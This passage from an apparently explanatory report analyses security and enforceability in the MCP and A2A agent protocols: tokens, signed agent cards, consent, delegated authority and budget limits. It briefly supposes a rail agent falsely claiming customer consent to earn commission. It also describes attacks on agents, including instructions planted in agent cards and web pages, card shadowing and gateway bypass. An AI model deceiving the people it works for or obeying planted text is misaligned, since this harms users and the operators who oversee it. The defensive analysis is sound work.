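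*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, advises servers with logins to use a well-known remedy, which is to check the handle together with the user's identity on every call. Online documents can be protected in the same way, so that having the link doesn't by itself give a stranger access. A server without logins can check only the handle, so it should generate handles with at least 128 random bits and make them expire. These measures are only recommendations, because MCP treats a handle as an ordinary string and so has nothing to attach a requirement to.

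The Model Context Protocol specification requires protection against harmful tampering with `requestState`, the string that a client returns with its answer. But according to the specification, the protections it recommends don't guarantee that a client uses the string only once. In the trip example, a client could return the same approved string twice before it expires and buy two nonrefundable tickets, unless the ticketing firm's server keeps its own record of completed sales.

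A broken connection can produce the same result by accident. If the connection fails just after the server sells the ticket, the client gets no reply and sends the call again under a new request number. The server has to recognize the second call as a repeat. Saltzer, Reed and Clark used duplicate messages as another of their examples, because an application that retries creates duplicates that the network handles as new messages.

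Zavodchik and colleagues list several other risks. A client can attach extra data to a message, including a claim to be an administrator, and MCP provides no signature that would let the server verify it. Tool developers can have an argument copied into a header for gateways to read, but if the argument is a password, it is also exposed to every proxy and log on the way. The MCP Apps extension lets servers supply interactive panels, and an attacker's script could run inside one. The host limits the damage by confining the panel to a sandbox, but the script could still show the user a fake request for a password. With Tasks, a client can start resource-intensive work with one small request and then disconnect.

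These duties are real, but developers already had most of them before July. Vaswani (2026) points out in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* that issuing a session ID was already optional under the previous revision. According to Alexander, sessions also meant little in practice, since ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one from launch until the user closed them. The session manager in the official Python library looked up sessions by ID without checking the user's identity, so any other logged-in user could take over a session with a leaked ID.

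Alexander also reports a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers. In 90 per cent of them, the server's own code never referred to the session ID. Only 2.5 per cent stored application data under it, and 0.5 per cent tied login data to it. Alexander was defending a proposal, an AI model classified the servers, and the sample excluded commercial servers with private code. Despite these limitations, so few servers used the session ID in their own code that sessions were probably not protecting much.

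The revision also made the protocol stricter in places. Servers may now question a user only while handling a request from that user's client, which earlier revisions only recommended. Zavodchik and colleagues count this as an improvement. They also warn that an attacker could get past a gateway that reads only headers by naming a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the body. According to the Model Context Protocol notes on the release candidate, servers reject requests whose header and body don't match, so the attack would work only on a server that skips this check. The maintainers also removed the command that listed a client's tasks, because without sessions they saw no safe way to show each client only its own tasks.

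The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, published an article that takes almost the opposite view to Akamai's, presenting the revision as the one that lets a company's platform team govern MCP like the rest of its infrastructure. Both views can be right, since Akamai's concerns the person who writes a server and the foundation's concerns the team that supervises many servers. Kale's own table assigns part of the new work to gateways.

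How much of the work falls to an individual developer also depends on the library. According to its documentation, the MCP library for TypeScript does not itself protect `requestState`, but it offers an optional helper that signs the string and by default rejects it after ten minutes. The Python library's *request_state* page describes a component that seals every outgoing string and verifies every returning one. A TypeScript developer who forgets the helper may break a formal requirement, and ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the omission because the server would still work with honest clients.

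### Gaps that no single endpoint can fill

Careful developers can't repair some faults alone because the faults lie in what the messages can express. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) identified three such faults in MCP's design as it stood before the July revision. A server could claim any permissions because nothing attested to them. It could also use sampling to slip instructions to the host's model without proof of their origin. Finally, trust in one server could spread to others connected to the same host.

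The July revision reduces the second problem, since sampling is being phased out and a server can send a question only in reply to a client's call. The first problem is harder for one firm to solve. If the ticketing firm wants to prove what its tool may do, other parties' programs must be able to read the proof, which requires a shared format. The Coalition for Secure AI's paper on MCP security (CoSAI, 2026) covers both good practice for operators and changes to the protocol.

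The further-layer camp goes beyond individual repairs and holds that a whole class of shared rules is missing. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, try to show this by scoring five protocols on what their specifications contain. They use six dimensions, drawn from organizational theory, research on multi-agent systems and corporate and legal standards:

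- membership: how agents join a group, receive roles and leave
- deliberation: how they take turns to make, challenge and answer arguments
- voting: how the group combines positions, with a quorum and rounds
- dissent preservation: how the result keeps a record of minority positions
- human escalation: when and how a decision goes to a person with authority
- audit and replay: a log that reveals tampering and allows others to reconstruct the decision

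A protocol gets 2 points for a dimension if its specification defines everything the dimension requires, 1 if it defines part, and 0 if it defines nothing. The maximum total is 12. Features that someone could build on top of the protocol don't count.

| Protocol | Purpose | Dimensions with 1 point | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | access to tools | audit | 1/12 |
| A2A | delegation between agents | membership | 1/12 |
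| ACP (Agent Communication Protocol) | structured messages between agents | membership, deliberation | 2/12 |
| ANP (Agent Network Protocol) | routing without a central registry | none | 0/12 |
| ERC-8004 (draft Ethereum standard) | registries of identity, reputation and validation | membership, audit | 2/12 |

No protocol gets full marks on any dimension, and the five together score 6 out of 60 points. The paper illustrates what is missing with five agents that must decide whether a system's design meets compliance rules. A moderator admits a security reviewer in the role of skeptic. The reviewer challenges a claim because it lacks evidence that stored data is encrypted, and the members vote without seeing each other's votes. A2A could carry all these messages as content, but the agents would have to agree among themselves on what the messages mean.

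Parts of the matrix are out of date or wrong. It covers MCP's November 2025 revision, and MCP's single point for audit was based partly on sessions, which the protocol no longer has. The July revision standardizes fields for tracing a request across programs, but A2A got no point for its optional tracing extension, so by the same standard MCP might now score zero. The matrix also counts ACP as a separate protocol, although ACP merged into A2A in August 2025.

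The paper dates Google's donation of A2A to the Linux Foundation to 2026 instead of June 2025, and it gives A2A's time in public as "6+ months" when more than a year had passed since the launch. Understating the time weakens the paper's point that nobody had proposed a governance extension for A2A since then.

The scores for human escalation look harsh. MCP lets a server ask the user for input, and an A2A task can pause as "authorization required". The authors reject MCP's feature because it doesn't specify when a decision must go to someone with authority, and they don't discuss the A2A state. By their own definition, a mechanism without such conditions seems to cover part of the dimension. Another scorer could give each protocol one more point, though each would still have only 2 out of 12.

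The choice of dimensions matters more than any of these errors. Kang and Diponegoro argue that their six are necessary and sufficient for governance, but they use "governance" to mean a group deciding something together. A rail agent and a hotel agent that each book one item don't need to vote. Kang and Diponegoro treat the allocation of resources as an outcome of governance and place payment in a different layer, so a protocol could score 12 out of 12 without having a field for a joint budget. The low scores are good evidence that these protocols don't support collective decisions by agents, which their designers weren't trying to support, but much weaker evidence about whether the protocols are safe.

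The authors conclude that governance is a missing architectural layer above the protocols. Yet they accept that all six dimensions could in theory become A2A extensions, and they expect extensions to narrow the gap considerably within six to twelve months. If that happens, the missing layer will look much like a set of optional features. Their case for a separate layer is stronger for MCP, because its division into clients and servers doesn't suit a group of equal agents.

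### A layer for identity and trust

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, argue that a different layer is missing. They focus on how one agent can prove to a stranger what it is, what it may do and what it has done, more than on how agents decide together. Their proposal has four layers, numbered from zero, and would run alongside MCP and A2A.

Layer 0 gives an agent a lasting identity. A standard web certificate ties a cryptographic key to a domain name, so the employee's company can confirm that it has reached the rail agency's domain, but not who wrote the agent or which code is running. An InterSAGE identity card covers the developer, the code package, the operator and the environment the agent runs in, with a separately verifiable signature for each. An attacker who broke into the rail agency's systems therefore could not pass off a different code package as the original.

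Layer 1 concerns discovery. In A2A, an agent describes itself in its agent card. InterSAGE lists each skill or tool as a signed credential from its supplier, tied to that one agent's identity. The rail agent could show the ticketing firm's credential for `book_ticket`, and another agent could not use a copy of it. This comes close to answering Maloyan and Namiot's complaint about unproven permissions.

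Layer 2 covers trust negotiation, in which the two agents authenticate each other and permissions pass down a chain. If P₁ is the set of permissions that the developer allows, and P₂, P₃ and P₄ are the sets at the three later stages, ending with the running agent, then

P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ P₃ ⊇ P₄.

Each stage can remove permissions but cannot add them. The signed credentials contain these limits, so a careless change to a company's access policy cannot give an agent a permission that an earlier stage withheld. The company can still apply its own, stricter policy separately.

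Layer 3 is for accountability. Each action goes into a log whose entries are linked so that altering one breaks the chain. The agent signs the log with a key that the system's kernel protects. This would make it hard for an operator to deny that its agent had bought the ticket. The layer also has places for payments and for tracing how much of a paid service each agent used.

InterSAGE describes itself as a positioning paper and leaves cryptographic proofs, performance tests and deployment experience to later publications. It evaluates its design against more than 50 related efforts and a list of six threats, including false identities and agents that exceed their delegated permissions. This comparison measures which features a design includes, but not whether they stop an attack, how much they slow agents down or whether separate teams could build compatible versions. The claim that InterSAGE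 is the only architecture to enforce all four layers together therefore rests on its proposed features, not on tests of a working system. The paper describes five of its nine security aspects in protocol-level detail and only outlines the other four, which include everything in Layer 3, for later work.

InterSAGE might not have prevented the overspend either. Its rule that permissions only shrink just requires that each agent have no more permission than the one that delegated to it. If the company's agent may spend 200 euros, it can give the rail agent and the hotel agent a limit of 200 euros each, and together they could spend 400. Preventing this requires a shared budget that shrinks as either agent spends, so some program has to keep a running total. Payment and usage tracing are the natural places to do that, but InterSAGE only outlines both.

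The same group had earlier proposed BlockA2A, a framework that recorded identities and actions on a blockchain. They now acknowledge that delays, fees and the need for a common ledger limited where it could work. Other proposed trust layers include Microsoft's AgentMesh, which applies policies to control what an agent may do while it runs. Its documentation compares it to the encryption layer of the web. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* uses trust scores from AgentMesh to decide which agents may reach a tool. Another proposal, AIP, puts identity and permissions into a token for each call. Zou and colleagues observe that such projects address the same problem with different mechanisms, and a firm that adopts one can't assume its suppliers will choose the same one.

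### Where each camp is weak

Those who want a further layer object mainly that no endpoint has information about the whole system. In the file transfer, one program has the entire file and a checksum that shows whether the copy is correct. In the trip, the company could at least have compared two prices with a limit. For other harms, no single party has the figures needed to detect the problem. For example, before a trade fair in Cologne, the agents of a thousand companies might each reserve three refundable rooms and plan to cancel two. Every company would be within its budget and every hotel would have valid bookings, but travelers couldn't find a room even though many were empty. No check at a single company or hotel would reveal the cause.

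The file transfer is easier than most agent tasks in two other ways. A failed copy does no harm, so the programs can try again, whereas a company that discovers an overspend after buying a nonrefundable ticket has lost the money. The people at both ends of a file transfer also want the copy to be right, but the rail agency may earn a commission on a more expensive ticket, and its agent can tell the ticketing firm that the customer agreed. The 1984 argument explains why the network can't do the endpoints' job, but gives no reason to expect that an endpoint will do it when its operator has other interests.

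Those who want safety to come from the endpoints can reply that a new layer depends on the same endpoints. InterSAGE's log is only as trustworthy as the kernel that guards the signing key, and that kernel runs on a machine the operator controls. A valid identity card shows who built an agent, but not whether it will do the sum correctly. Firms also have to adopt the layer voluntarily, as they did MCP and A2A, but with less to gain at first. MCP connected a program to tools as soon as a developer installed it, whereas an identity card has little use until other firms ask for one. Kang and Diponegoro see the absence of governance extensions for A2A as an opportunity for researchers, but it could equally mean that few firms have wanted them.

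Endpoint measures are voluntary too, since nobody makes a host ask for consent. But a company that starts adding up quotes benefits the same day, whatever its suppliers do, while a shared layer is of little use until the other firms in the chain have it. If half of all firms have adopted the layer, each independently of the others, the chance that all five firms in the trip have it is only about 3 per cent (0.5⁵). Real adoption would be less random, because a large customer can insist that its suppliers use the same layer.

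## Which safety properties a protocol can enforce

A protocol enforces a rule when an action that breaks the rule fails. MCP and A2A enforce some rules in this sense. For example, if the rail agent sends the ticketing firm an expired token, the firm's server refuses the request and the purchase fails. MCP's specification also states a rule about consent but does not enforce it, because a host that buys a ticket without asking anyone still gets the ticket.

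A protocol can enforce a rule only under these conditions:

- A breach shows in the messages.
- Some party can recognize the breach from the messages it receives.
- That party can refuse to go on, and will.

A specification is only text, so a program has to refuse whatever violates it. A quick way to apply the criterion is to ask which program must be trustworthy for the rule to hold. The token rule holds if the ticketing firm's server is trustworthy, even if the rail agent is not. The consent rule holds only if the host is trustworthy, and the host is the program that would break it.

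### What a monitor can stop

Computer security has a similar but more exact criterion. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop the program before it breaks a policy. Firewalls and operating-system access controls work this way. So does a server or gateway that checks each incoming message, if we count the messages as the steps.

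Schneider asked which policies a monitor of this sort could enforce at all. Write σ for a run of the program, meaning a finite or infinite sequence of steps, and σ[..i] for its first i steps. Let p(σ) be true if the run is acceptable. The policy then has to meet three conditions:

1. It judges each run by itself, so a system complies exactly when p(σ) is true of every one of its runs.
2. Nothing that happens later can repair a breach. If p(τ) is false for a finite run τ, then p(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
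3. Every breach shows after finitely many steps. If p(σ) is false, then p(σ[..i]) is false for some i.

Computer scientists call a policy that meets all three a safety property. The term covers any rule of the form "this bad thing never happens", whether or not the bad thing is dangerous. "Nobody buys a ticket without permission" is a safety property, because the first such purchase is a breach that no later step can undo. "Every paid ticket eventually arrives" is not one, because after any finite wait the ticket might still come. In a similar example from Schneider about online commerce, a monitor can stop a seller from doing anything except serving a customer who has paid, but it can't make the seller serve that customer, because a seller who does nothing takes no step the monitor could block.

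A deadline would turn the rule about tickets into a safety property, but a monitor couldn't enforce it. If the ticket must arrive within 60 seconds, the bad event is the sixtieth second passing without it, and a monitor can't stop time from passing. By Schneider's result, no monitor can enforce a policy that isn't a safety property, but some safety properties are also unenforceable because the monitor lacks control over what it watches. The monitor must also observe every relevant step, and the program it watches must not be able to tamper with it.

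A payment service that holds the customer's money until the ticket arrives could enforce more, because it can delay a step as well as refuse one. But it would be an additional party to the sale, and neither MCP nor A2A provides such a service.

In Schneider's theory, a monitor can enforce a spending limit. Basin et al. (2012), refining Schneider's work, note that monitors can enforce access rules that depend on past events. To enforce a 200-euro limit, a monitor only has to add up past purchases and refuse any that would push the total over 200 euros. But Schneider's monitor observes every relevant step, while the messages for the trip to Cologne pass between five firms and no single program receives them all.

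### Breaches that no single run reveals

Some policies can't be checked one run at a time. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a service whose response time must average at most one second over all its runs. Whether a run with a five-second delay is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. In the paper's notation, an ordinary property is a set P of acceptable runs, and a system whose runs form the set T satisfies it if T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty H is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by its set of runs, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H.

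Clarkson and Schneider found that all the policies on secret information they examined were hyperproperties, and A2A contains one such policy. According to Ghumare, an agent should give the same answer whether a task doesn't exist or the client isn't allowed to see it. Otherwise a rival could learn which task identifiers are in use by trying them.

If a rival asks the rail agent for someone else's task and gets the reply "access denied", the rival learns that the task exists, because the agent would otherwise have answered "not found". The reply is well formed and keeps the task's contents secret. The leak depends on how the agent would answer a different request, so a gateway that reads one exchange at a time has no reason to refuse the reply. A tester can find the fault in a minute by requesting someone else's task and a nonexistent one, then comparing the replies. Conformance tests can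 therefore catch some breaches that no program could refuse as they happened.

Clarkson and Schneider also describe a system that splits a secret into k shares. A run that outputs one share is harmless, but a set of runs that together output all k shares reveals the secret. For policies where k runs are enough to show a breach, they prove that a system complies exactly when k copies of it, running side by side, satisfy an ordinary safety property. The theorem can be used to prove things about a system in advance. It also suggests that a monitor would need access to all k runs at once to stop such a breach in progress.

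### Ten properties compared

The table applies the criterion to ten properties that operators might want from MCP and A2A.

| Property | Current rule | Mandatory? | Who checks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bound to one server | MCP: server rejects tokens meant for other servers | yes, where a server uses logins | server | stolen tokens |
| Issuer validation | MCP: client compares the issuer with its own record | yes, if the reply names an issuer | client | replies that name none |
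| Signed agent cards | A2A: publisher may sign, client should verify | no | client | whether the card is true |
| Version negotiation | both: each request states a version | yes | receiving program | whether a program behaves as its version requires |
| Tracing | MCP: standard names for trace fields | no | nobody | missing or invented traces |
| Informed consent | MCP: host asks the user | only as a principle | host, about itself | whether anyone saw or understood the question |
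| Honest tool descriptions | MCP: host distrusts descriptions from untrusted servers | no | nobody | what the tool really does |
| Data apart from instructions | both: separate fields | form only | nobody | how the model reads the text |
| Shrinking authority | none that spans several firms | no | nobody | what each delegate may pass on |
| Joint budget | none | no | nobody | the total |

### Tokens that work at only one server

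MCP's login rules come closest to meeting the criterion in full. They build on OAuth and, according to Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening*, have tied each token to a single server since June 2025. When the rail agent first calls the ticketing firm without a token, the server returns error 401 and the address of a file that names its login service. The agent then asks that service for a token. The Model Context Protocol specification requires the agent to name the ticketing firm's server in the `resource` field, both when it asks for permission and when it collects the token. The server must reject any token issued for use elsewhere.

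Suppose the hotel agent sends its token to the reservations firm, and an attacker inside that firm tries the token at the ticketing firm. The ticketing firm's server rejects the token because it names a different recipient. The ticketing firm has good reason to make this check, since it would otherwise sell the attacker tickets on someone else's account.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* states that the `resource` field ties a token to a server only if the login service supports it, although clients must always send the field. A server that receives a token without a named recipient must reject it or verify in some other way that the token is intended for that server.

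Stolen tokens are harder to guard against. An attacker who copies the rail agent's token for the ticketing firm can use it there, and the requests look legitimate. The specification advises login services to issue short-lived tokens, which limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. Login is optional, and none of these rules apply to a server that skips it.

Tokens also carry permissions called scopes, such as `files:write`. If a token lacks the scope for an operation, the server can refuse the request with a 403 error and name the required scope. Access control is one of Schneider's examples of a safety property, so MCP can enforce it.

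### Who issued the login code

In a mix-up attack, an attacker makes a client that uses several login services confuse one with another. Suppose the rail agent uses both the ticketing firm's login service and one that an attacker controls. The agent starts a login at the attacker's service, which redirects the user's browser to the ticketing firm's. The user logs in there, and the ticketing firm's service sends the agent a code to exchange for a token. The agent still has the attacker's service on record for this login, so it sends the code to the attacker.

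July's check of the `iss` field, which identifies the sender, guards against this. Before opening the browser, the client must record the address of the login service it has chosen. The Model Context Protocol specification requires this address to match the one in the reply character for character. If they differ, the client may not even display an error message from the reply. In the example, the field contains the address of the ticketing firm's service, but the client recorded the address of the attacker's, so the login stops.

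The Model Context Protocol's release post says that this change "closes an authorization-server mix-up hole", but it does so only where login services send the field, which remains voluntary. A client rejects a reply for lacking the field only if the service in the client's record has announced that it sends one. In this attack, the record names the attacker's service, which need not announce anything. If the honest service leaves the field out, the client accepts the reply and sends the code to the attacker.

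MCP is stricter about PKCE, a technique that protects a login code from interception. The client creates a secret at the start of a login and must present it to redeem the code, so someone who steals only the code can't use it. If a login service doesn't announce support for PKCE, the client must refuse to proceed. A login service therefore has to support PKCE to work with MCP clients, whereas omitting `iss` has no such consequence for now.

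Another rule from July forbids clients from using credentials issued by one login service at another. Each client enforces this rule only on itself. An honest service would probably reject credentials it had not issued, but a dishonest one could keep them and try them elsewhere.

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) reviews all six of July's changes to authorization and finds no fundamentally new concept among them. According to Tabata, the changes are valuable because they make it clearer which service issued what to whom. Protocols are well suited to conveying such facts because an issuer can state them in a form that the receiver can check immediately.

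### Signed agent cards

An agent card specifies where a client should send its work, so a false card can do a lot of damage. According to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, an attacker who alters a card could direct calls to another host, remove a login requirement or advertise skills that the real agent lacks. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address.

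The same JSON content can be written in a different order or with different spacing, so a publisher first puts its card into a standard form. It signs that form with a private key and attaches the signature, the key's name and, optionally, the URL of a file containing its public keys. The client puts the fetched card into the same form and checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the agent's address.

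Under A2A 1.0, publishers may sign their cards and clients should verify any signatures, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, an article on the site of gateway vendor API7. An attacker who replaces a card can therefore leave the signature out, and a client that verifies only the signatures it finds will accept the card. A company can close this gap by refusing unsigned cards from agencies that it knows sign their cards. A2A's Python library makes this easy because its verifier raises an error when a card has no signature.

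An attacker could also sign the false card with its own key and attach the address of its own key file. The signature would then pass the mathematical check. To catch this, the client needs a list of keys or organizations it accepts and a way to learn that an owner has withdrawn a key. A2A leaves both to the operator.

Even a genuine signature from the rail agency proves only that the agency published the card. If the agency uses the card to promise the cheapest fare on every route, it can't later deny the promise, but the employee may still pay too much.

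### Versions and traces

Both protocols enforce version agreement fairly well, because a program that can't read a message can do little except refuse it. An MCP server returns an error if it doesn't support the version stated in a request, and since July every server must also be able to list its supported versions when asked. Google Cloud's A2A reference page marks the version of each interface on an agent's card as required, and the Agentic AI Foundation says the client must repeat that version in every request.

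A server can announce the July revision and still skip half the checks it requires, so the version number does not guarantee the server's behavior. A client's self-reported name is no more reliable, since MCP only recommends that clients include one and cannot verify it.

Tracing fails the criterion. The Model Context Protocol changelog mentions three standard fields (`traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`) and describes the addition as documenting conventions. If a later revision made `traceparent` mandatory, the ticketing firm could refuse any request without it, but a rail agent that wanted to hide where a purchase came from could send a new identifier. The firm couldn't detect the breach because it never received the A2A message with the original identifier. Tracing can still help honest firms find a fault together.

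### Consent

The login page is the best place to enforce consent because the login service runs it and can withhold the token until someone clicks to approve. MCP adds a rule for proxies, which are servers that pass requests on to another company's service. If a proxy uses one fixed identity there for all its clients, that company's login service can't tell them apart, so the proxy must ask for the user's consent for each newly registered client before it forwards a login.

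But a click at login approves a class of actions, such as writing files, rather than a single action, such as buying a nonrefundable ticket. For single actions, the server depends on the host. Under a draft Model Context Protocol extension for file transfers, presented in November 2026, the host gets the user's approval before sending a file, or applies the agent's own policy if no user is present. The server can't tell from the call which of these happened, or whether either did. It can check that the file is intact, though, because the extension lets a tool demand a digest, a short value computed from the file's contents. The server can recompute the digest from the file it receives and refuse the file if the values differ.

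A2A's rules are meant to keep an approval from being used for more than the person intended. When a task pauses as "authorization required", the pause itself does not grant authorization, and an agent must not assume that a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages on the same task. Credentials should also be sent over a separate channel, because every agent in a delegation chain could read one passed through the chain. These rules are sensible, but the limit on reuse relies on the agent that received the credential not to use it again, and the company that approved the first use may not learn of a second.

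None of this ensures that consent is informed. A signature from the employee's own device could show that somebody pressed a button, but not that she had read the refund terms.

### Honest descriptions and planted instructions

A tool's description is a claim about a program that runs on someone else's machine. The ticketing firm might describe `book_ticket` as selling the cheapest available seat. The rail agent receives a ticket and a price, but to check that the seat was the cheapest, it would need the firm's list of unsold seats, which MCP doesn't require the firm to send.

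If a tool declares that its result contains a price in euros, the client can reject a result without one. A host can also keep a copy of the tool description that a person approved and stop using the tool if the description changes. But a tool that books the right ticket and then sells the customer's travel plans to an advertiser would pass both checks.

Keeping data apart from instructions is also difficult. Both protocols put requests, descriptions and results in separate fields that an ordinary program can always tell apart, but the AI model reads them all as text. Ghumare mentions agent cards whose descriptions or sample prompts contain instructions aimed at the client's model. A valid signature on such a card would confirm only that the planted text had not been altered in transit.

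Ideally, outside text would inform the model but not command it. No monitor can check this rule from a single run. Suppose the rail agent reads a web page about the route and then books a first-class seat. The messages don't show whether the page caused the booking. To find out, one would have to compare this run with what the agent would have done after reading a different page. Even that comparison wouldn't show whether the agent broke the rule, because some influence is legitimate. For example, the agent is supposed to use timetables to decide what to book.

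A monitor can instead enforce a cruder rule. One of Schneider's examples is a policy that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The policy is stricter than necessary, since many of those messages would be harmless, but it is a safety property, and it keeps the program from sending out what it has read. A host could likewise block all payments once its model has read text from an unknown source, though this would also block legitimate bookings. Only a program that handles both the reading and the payment can apply such a rule, which in practice means the host or a gateway that carries all the host's traffic.

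### Authority that should shrink

When the company's agent delegates part of the trip, the rail agent should get no more authority than the company's agent has. MCP's login rules cover the link between one client and one server and don't compare the authority granted there with the authority granted on the next link. A server that needs another company's service must not pass on the token it received from its client and has to get a separate one from that company's login service. This ban stops firms from using a customer's token where the customer never meant it to go, but it also leaves the next firm in the chain with no evidence of what the customer originally allowed.

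Permissions on a single link tend to grow. If a server refuses a request because a scope is missing, the specification recommends that the client request a new token covering both the missing scopes and those it has already requested. Otherwise, the client might lose the earlier scopes and have to send the user back to the login page. The login service can still refuse the request, but the procedure has no step for giving up a scope once the job that needed it is done.

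A protocol could enforce shrinking authority if every credential included the one it came from. The ticketing firm would then receive the whole chain, check each signature and verify that permissions only shrink along it, as InterSAGE proposes. The firm could see any breach in the message and refuse the sale. MCP and A2A can't enforce this property today mainly because they lack a common format for the chain, which a future extension could supply. Sharing the chain would reduce privacy somewhat, since the ticketing firm would learn on whose behalf the rail agency was buying.

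### How much of a wish fits into a mandate

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, attempts to put a user's wishes into signed messages called mandates. In its first version, a cart mandate fixes the exact goods and price for a purchase that the user confirms in person. An intent mandate describes what the agent may buy when the user isn't there to confirm.

A cart mandate meets the criterion well. If the employee signs for one night at a hotel for 80 euros and the hotel tries to charge 95, the payment company can compare the two figures and refuse the charge. An intent mandate has to cover purchases that nobody has seen yet, and how well it does so depends on the kind of request.

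| What the employee wants | Form it could take | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| To pay at most 200 euros for this room | a number | hotel or payment company |
| To book by Friday | a date | hotel or payment company |
| A quiet room near the trade fair | ordinary words | nobody, with any certainty |
| To spend at most 200 euros on the whole trip | a number | only someone who knows of the other purchases |

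A protocol can enforce the user's wish for a quiet room only if the mandate's description includes it. In AP2's first version, the shopping agent writes that description in ordinary words and the user confirms it, so the signature proves that she accepted the agent's wording. If the agent wrote "hotel near the fair" and left out the need for quiet, every later check would succeed and she could still get a noisy room. The mandate would at least help in a dispute over who should pay, because it records what she agreed to.

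A spending limit for the whole trip is clear and easy to state in a mandate, but the hotel can't check whether a booking would exceed it because it doesn't know the trip's other charges.

### Three valid purchases, 240 euros

Suppose the employee adds a client dinner to the trip, still on a budget of 200 euros. The company's agent now delegates the train, the room and the dinner to three separate agents. Each gets a signed credential for purchases of up to 200 euros and spends 80, so the total is 240 euros, which is 40 euros over budget. This happens even though all the signatures are valid, every token names the right server, no delegate has more authority than the company's agent, and no seller charges more than the credential allows.

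Call the three amounts x₁, x₂ and x₃. Each seller can enforce the limit on its own sale. Schneider shows that several monitors working together enforce the conjunction of their separate policies, which here is

x₁ ≤ 200 and x₂ ≤ 200 and x₃ ≤ 200.

This permits a total of up to 600 euros. The company wanted x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 200, which is also a safety property, because the purchase that takes the total past 200 is a bad event at a definite moment. But a monitor can enforce this limit only if it has a record of all three purchases, and each seller knows of only one. Each sale, like each share of the split secret, is harmless on its own.

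One remedy is to divide the budget before delegating. If the three limits L₁, L₂ and L₃ add up to no more than 200 euros, and each seller enforces its own, the total can't exceed 200, and the sellers don't need to exchange any information. No seller can verify the sum, though, because the other limits are in other messages. The company therefore needs a single issuer that grants all spending authority for the trip and records what it has granted. Fixed shares can also block a trip that is within budget. With 66 euros each, the agents couldn't book a 120-euro train, a 50-euro room and a 20-euro dinner, which total 190.

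A shared ledger is more flexible. It is a program that keeps one running total for the trip, and each seller asks it for approval before completing a sale.

| Request | Total before | Total if approved | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train, 80 euros | 0 | 80 | approve |
| Room, 80 euros | 80 | 160 | approve |
| Dinner, 80 euros | 160 | 240 | refuse |

The ledger has to handle requests one at a time. If the requests for the room and the dinner arrive together, and the ledger checks both against a total of 80 before adding either, each appears to bring the total to 160. The ledger approves both, and the trip costs 240 euros again. The ledger must also subtract the amount if a sale falls through, and it must recognize when a seller repeats a request after a broken connection, or it will count one ticket twice.

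Companies already have something like this in payment cards. If all three sellers charge one card with a 200-euro limit, the issuer declines the charge for the dinner. This works because every payment reaches the same issuer. It fails if the agencies pay the sellers from their own accounts and invoice the company at the end of the month.

MCP or A2A could make such a ledger easier to use. A new field could hold the ledger's address and its approval for a sale, and a new rule could require sellers to refuse purchases without an approval. Sellers could check for the approval in the messages they receive. But the ledger would be a new shared component that somebody would have to run and keep available, since no seller could complete a sale while it was down. Its operator would learn about every purchase on the trip, including details that the firms now keep from each other. A seller that skipped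 the ledger would also escape the limit unless another party, such as a bank, withheld payment for unapproved sales.

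## How far deployed systems follow the protocols' rules

A server that uses MCP's login scheme can reject every token meant for another service. But this protects the ticketing firm only if the firm has turned the login on and its code checks who each token is for. Researchers have recently begun to measure how often both are true, mostly by scanning the public internet.

### How many servers ask for a login

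Four surveys give figures, and each drew its sample differently. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for traces of MCP on FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. The study sent an MCP handshake to 28,715 candidate addresses and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) gathered addresses from eleven public sources in July 2026, confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them with a purpose-built scanner.

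Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, searched for risky patterns in the source code of 14,353 of the 21,643 servers listed in MCP's official registry in August 2026, but did not contact any servers. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried 179 addresses from the official registry and from Smithery, a commercial host for MCP servers, and reached 76. Sohail's paper came out in September 2026 but gives June 2025 as the date of its measurements.

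| Survey | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | 40.55% no login, 30.45% OAuth, 29% a fixed key or token |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | 91.8% without OAuth |
| Kraishan | code of 14,353 servers | 9.57% with signs of open access, about 6.8% after correction |
| Sohail | 76 reachable servers | 63 asked for a login, 7 were open, 6 failed to connect |

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. Padilla's 91.8 per cent includes servers that rely on a fixed key instead of OAuth, and the comparable share in Zhou and colleagues' survey is about 70 per cent. Kraishan counted code that, for example, accepts connections from any network or turns authentication off. Most registry entries offer a package for users to install, so this code often isn't running on a public server. Kraishan checked 42 of these findings by hand and rejected 12,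 so the corrected figure is lower.

The first and last surveys probably differ because they covered servers hosted in different places. Zhou and colleagues warn that the search engines they used may miss servers behind content delivery networks, which relay traffic for other people's sites. In Sohail's sample, 65 of the 76 servers were on the network of Cloudflare, a content delivery provider. So servers that individuals set up on their own are probably overrepresented in the first survey and underrepresented in the last.

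In Sohail's sample, whether a server required a login depended heavily on its host. Of the 56 servers on Smithery, 53 required a login and none was open. Of the 20 hosted elsewhere, 10 required a login and 7 were open. Smithery puts its own login service in front of the servers it hosts, so their owners get a login automatically. Sohail notes that cautious owners may also be more likely to choose Smithery. The sample is small.

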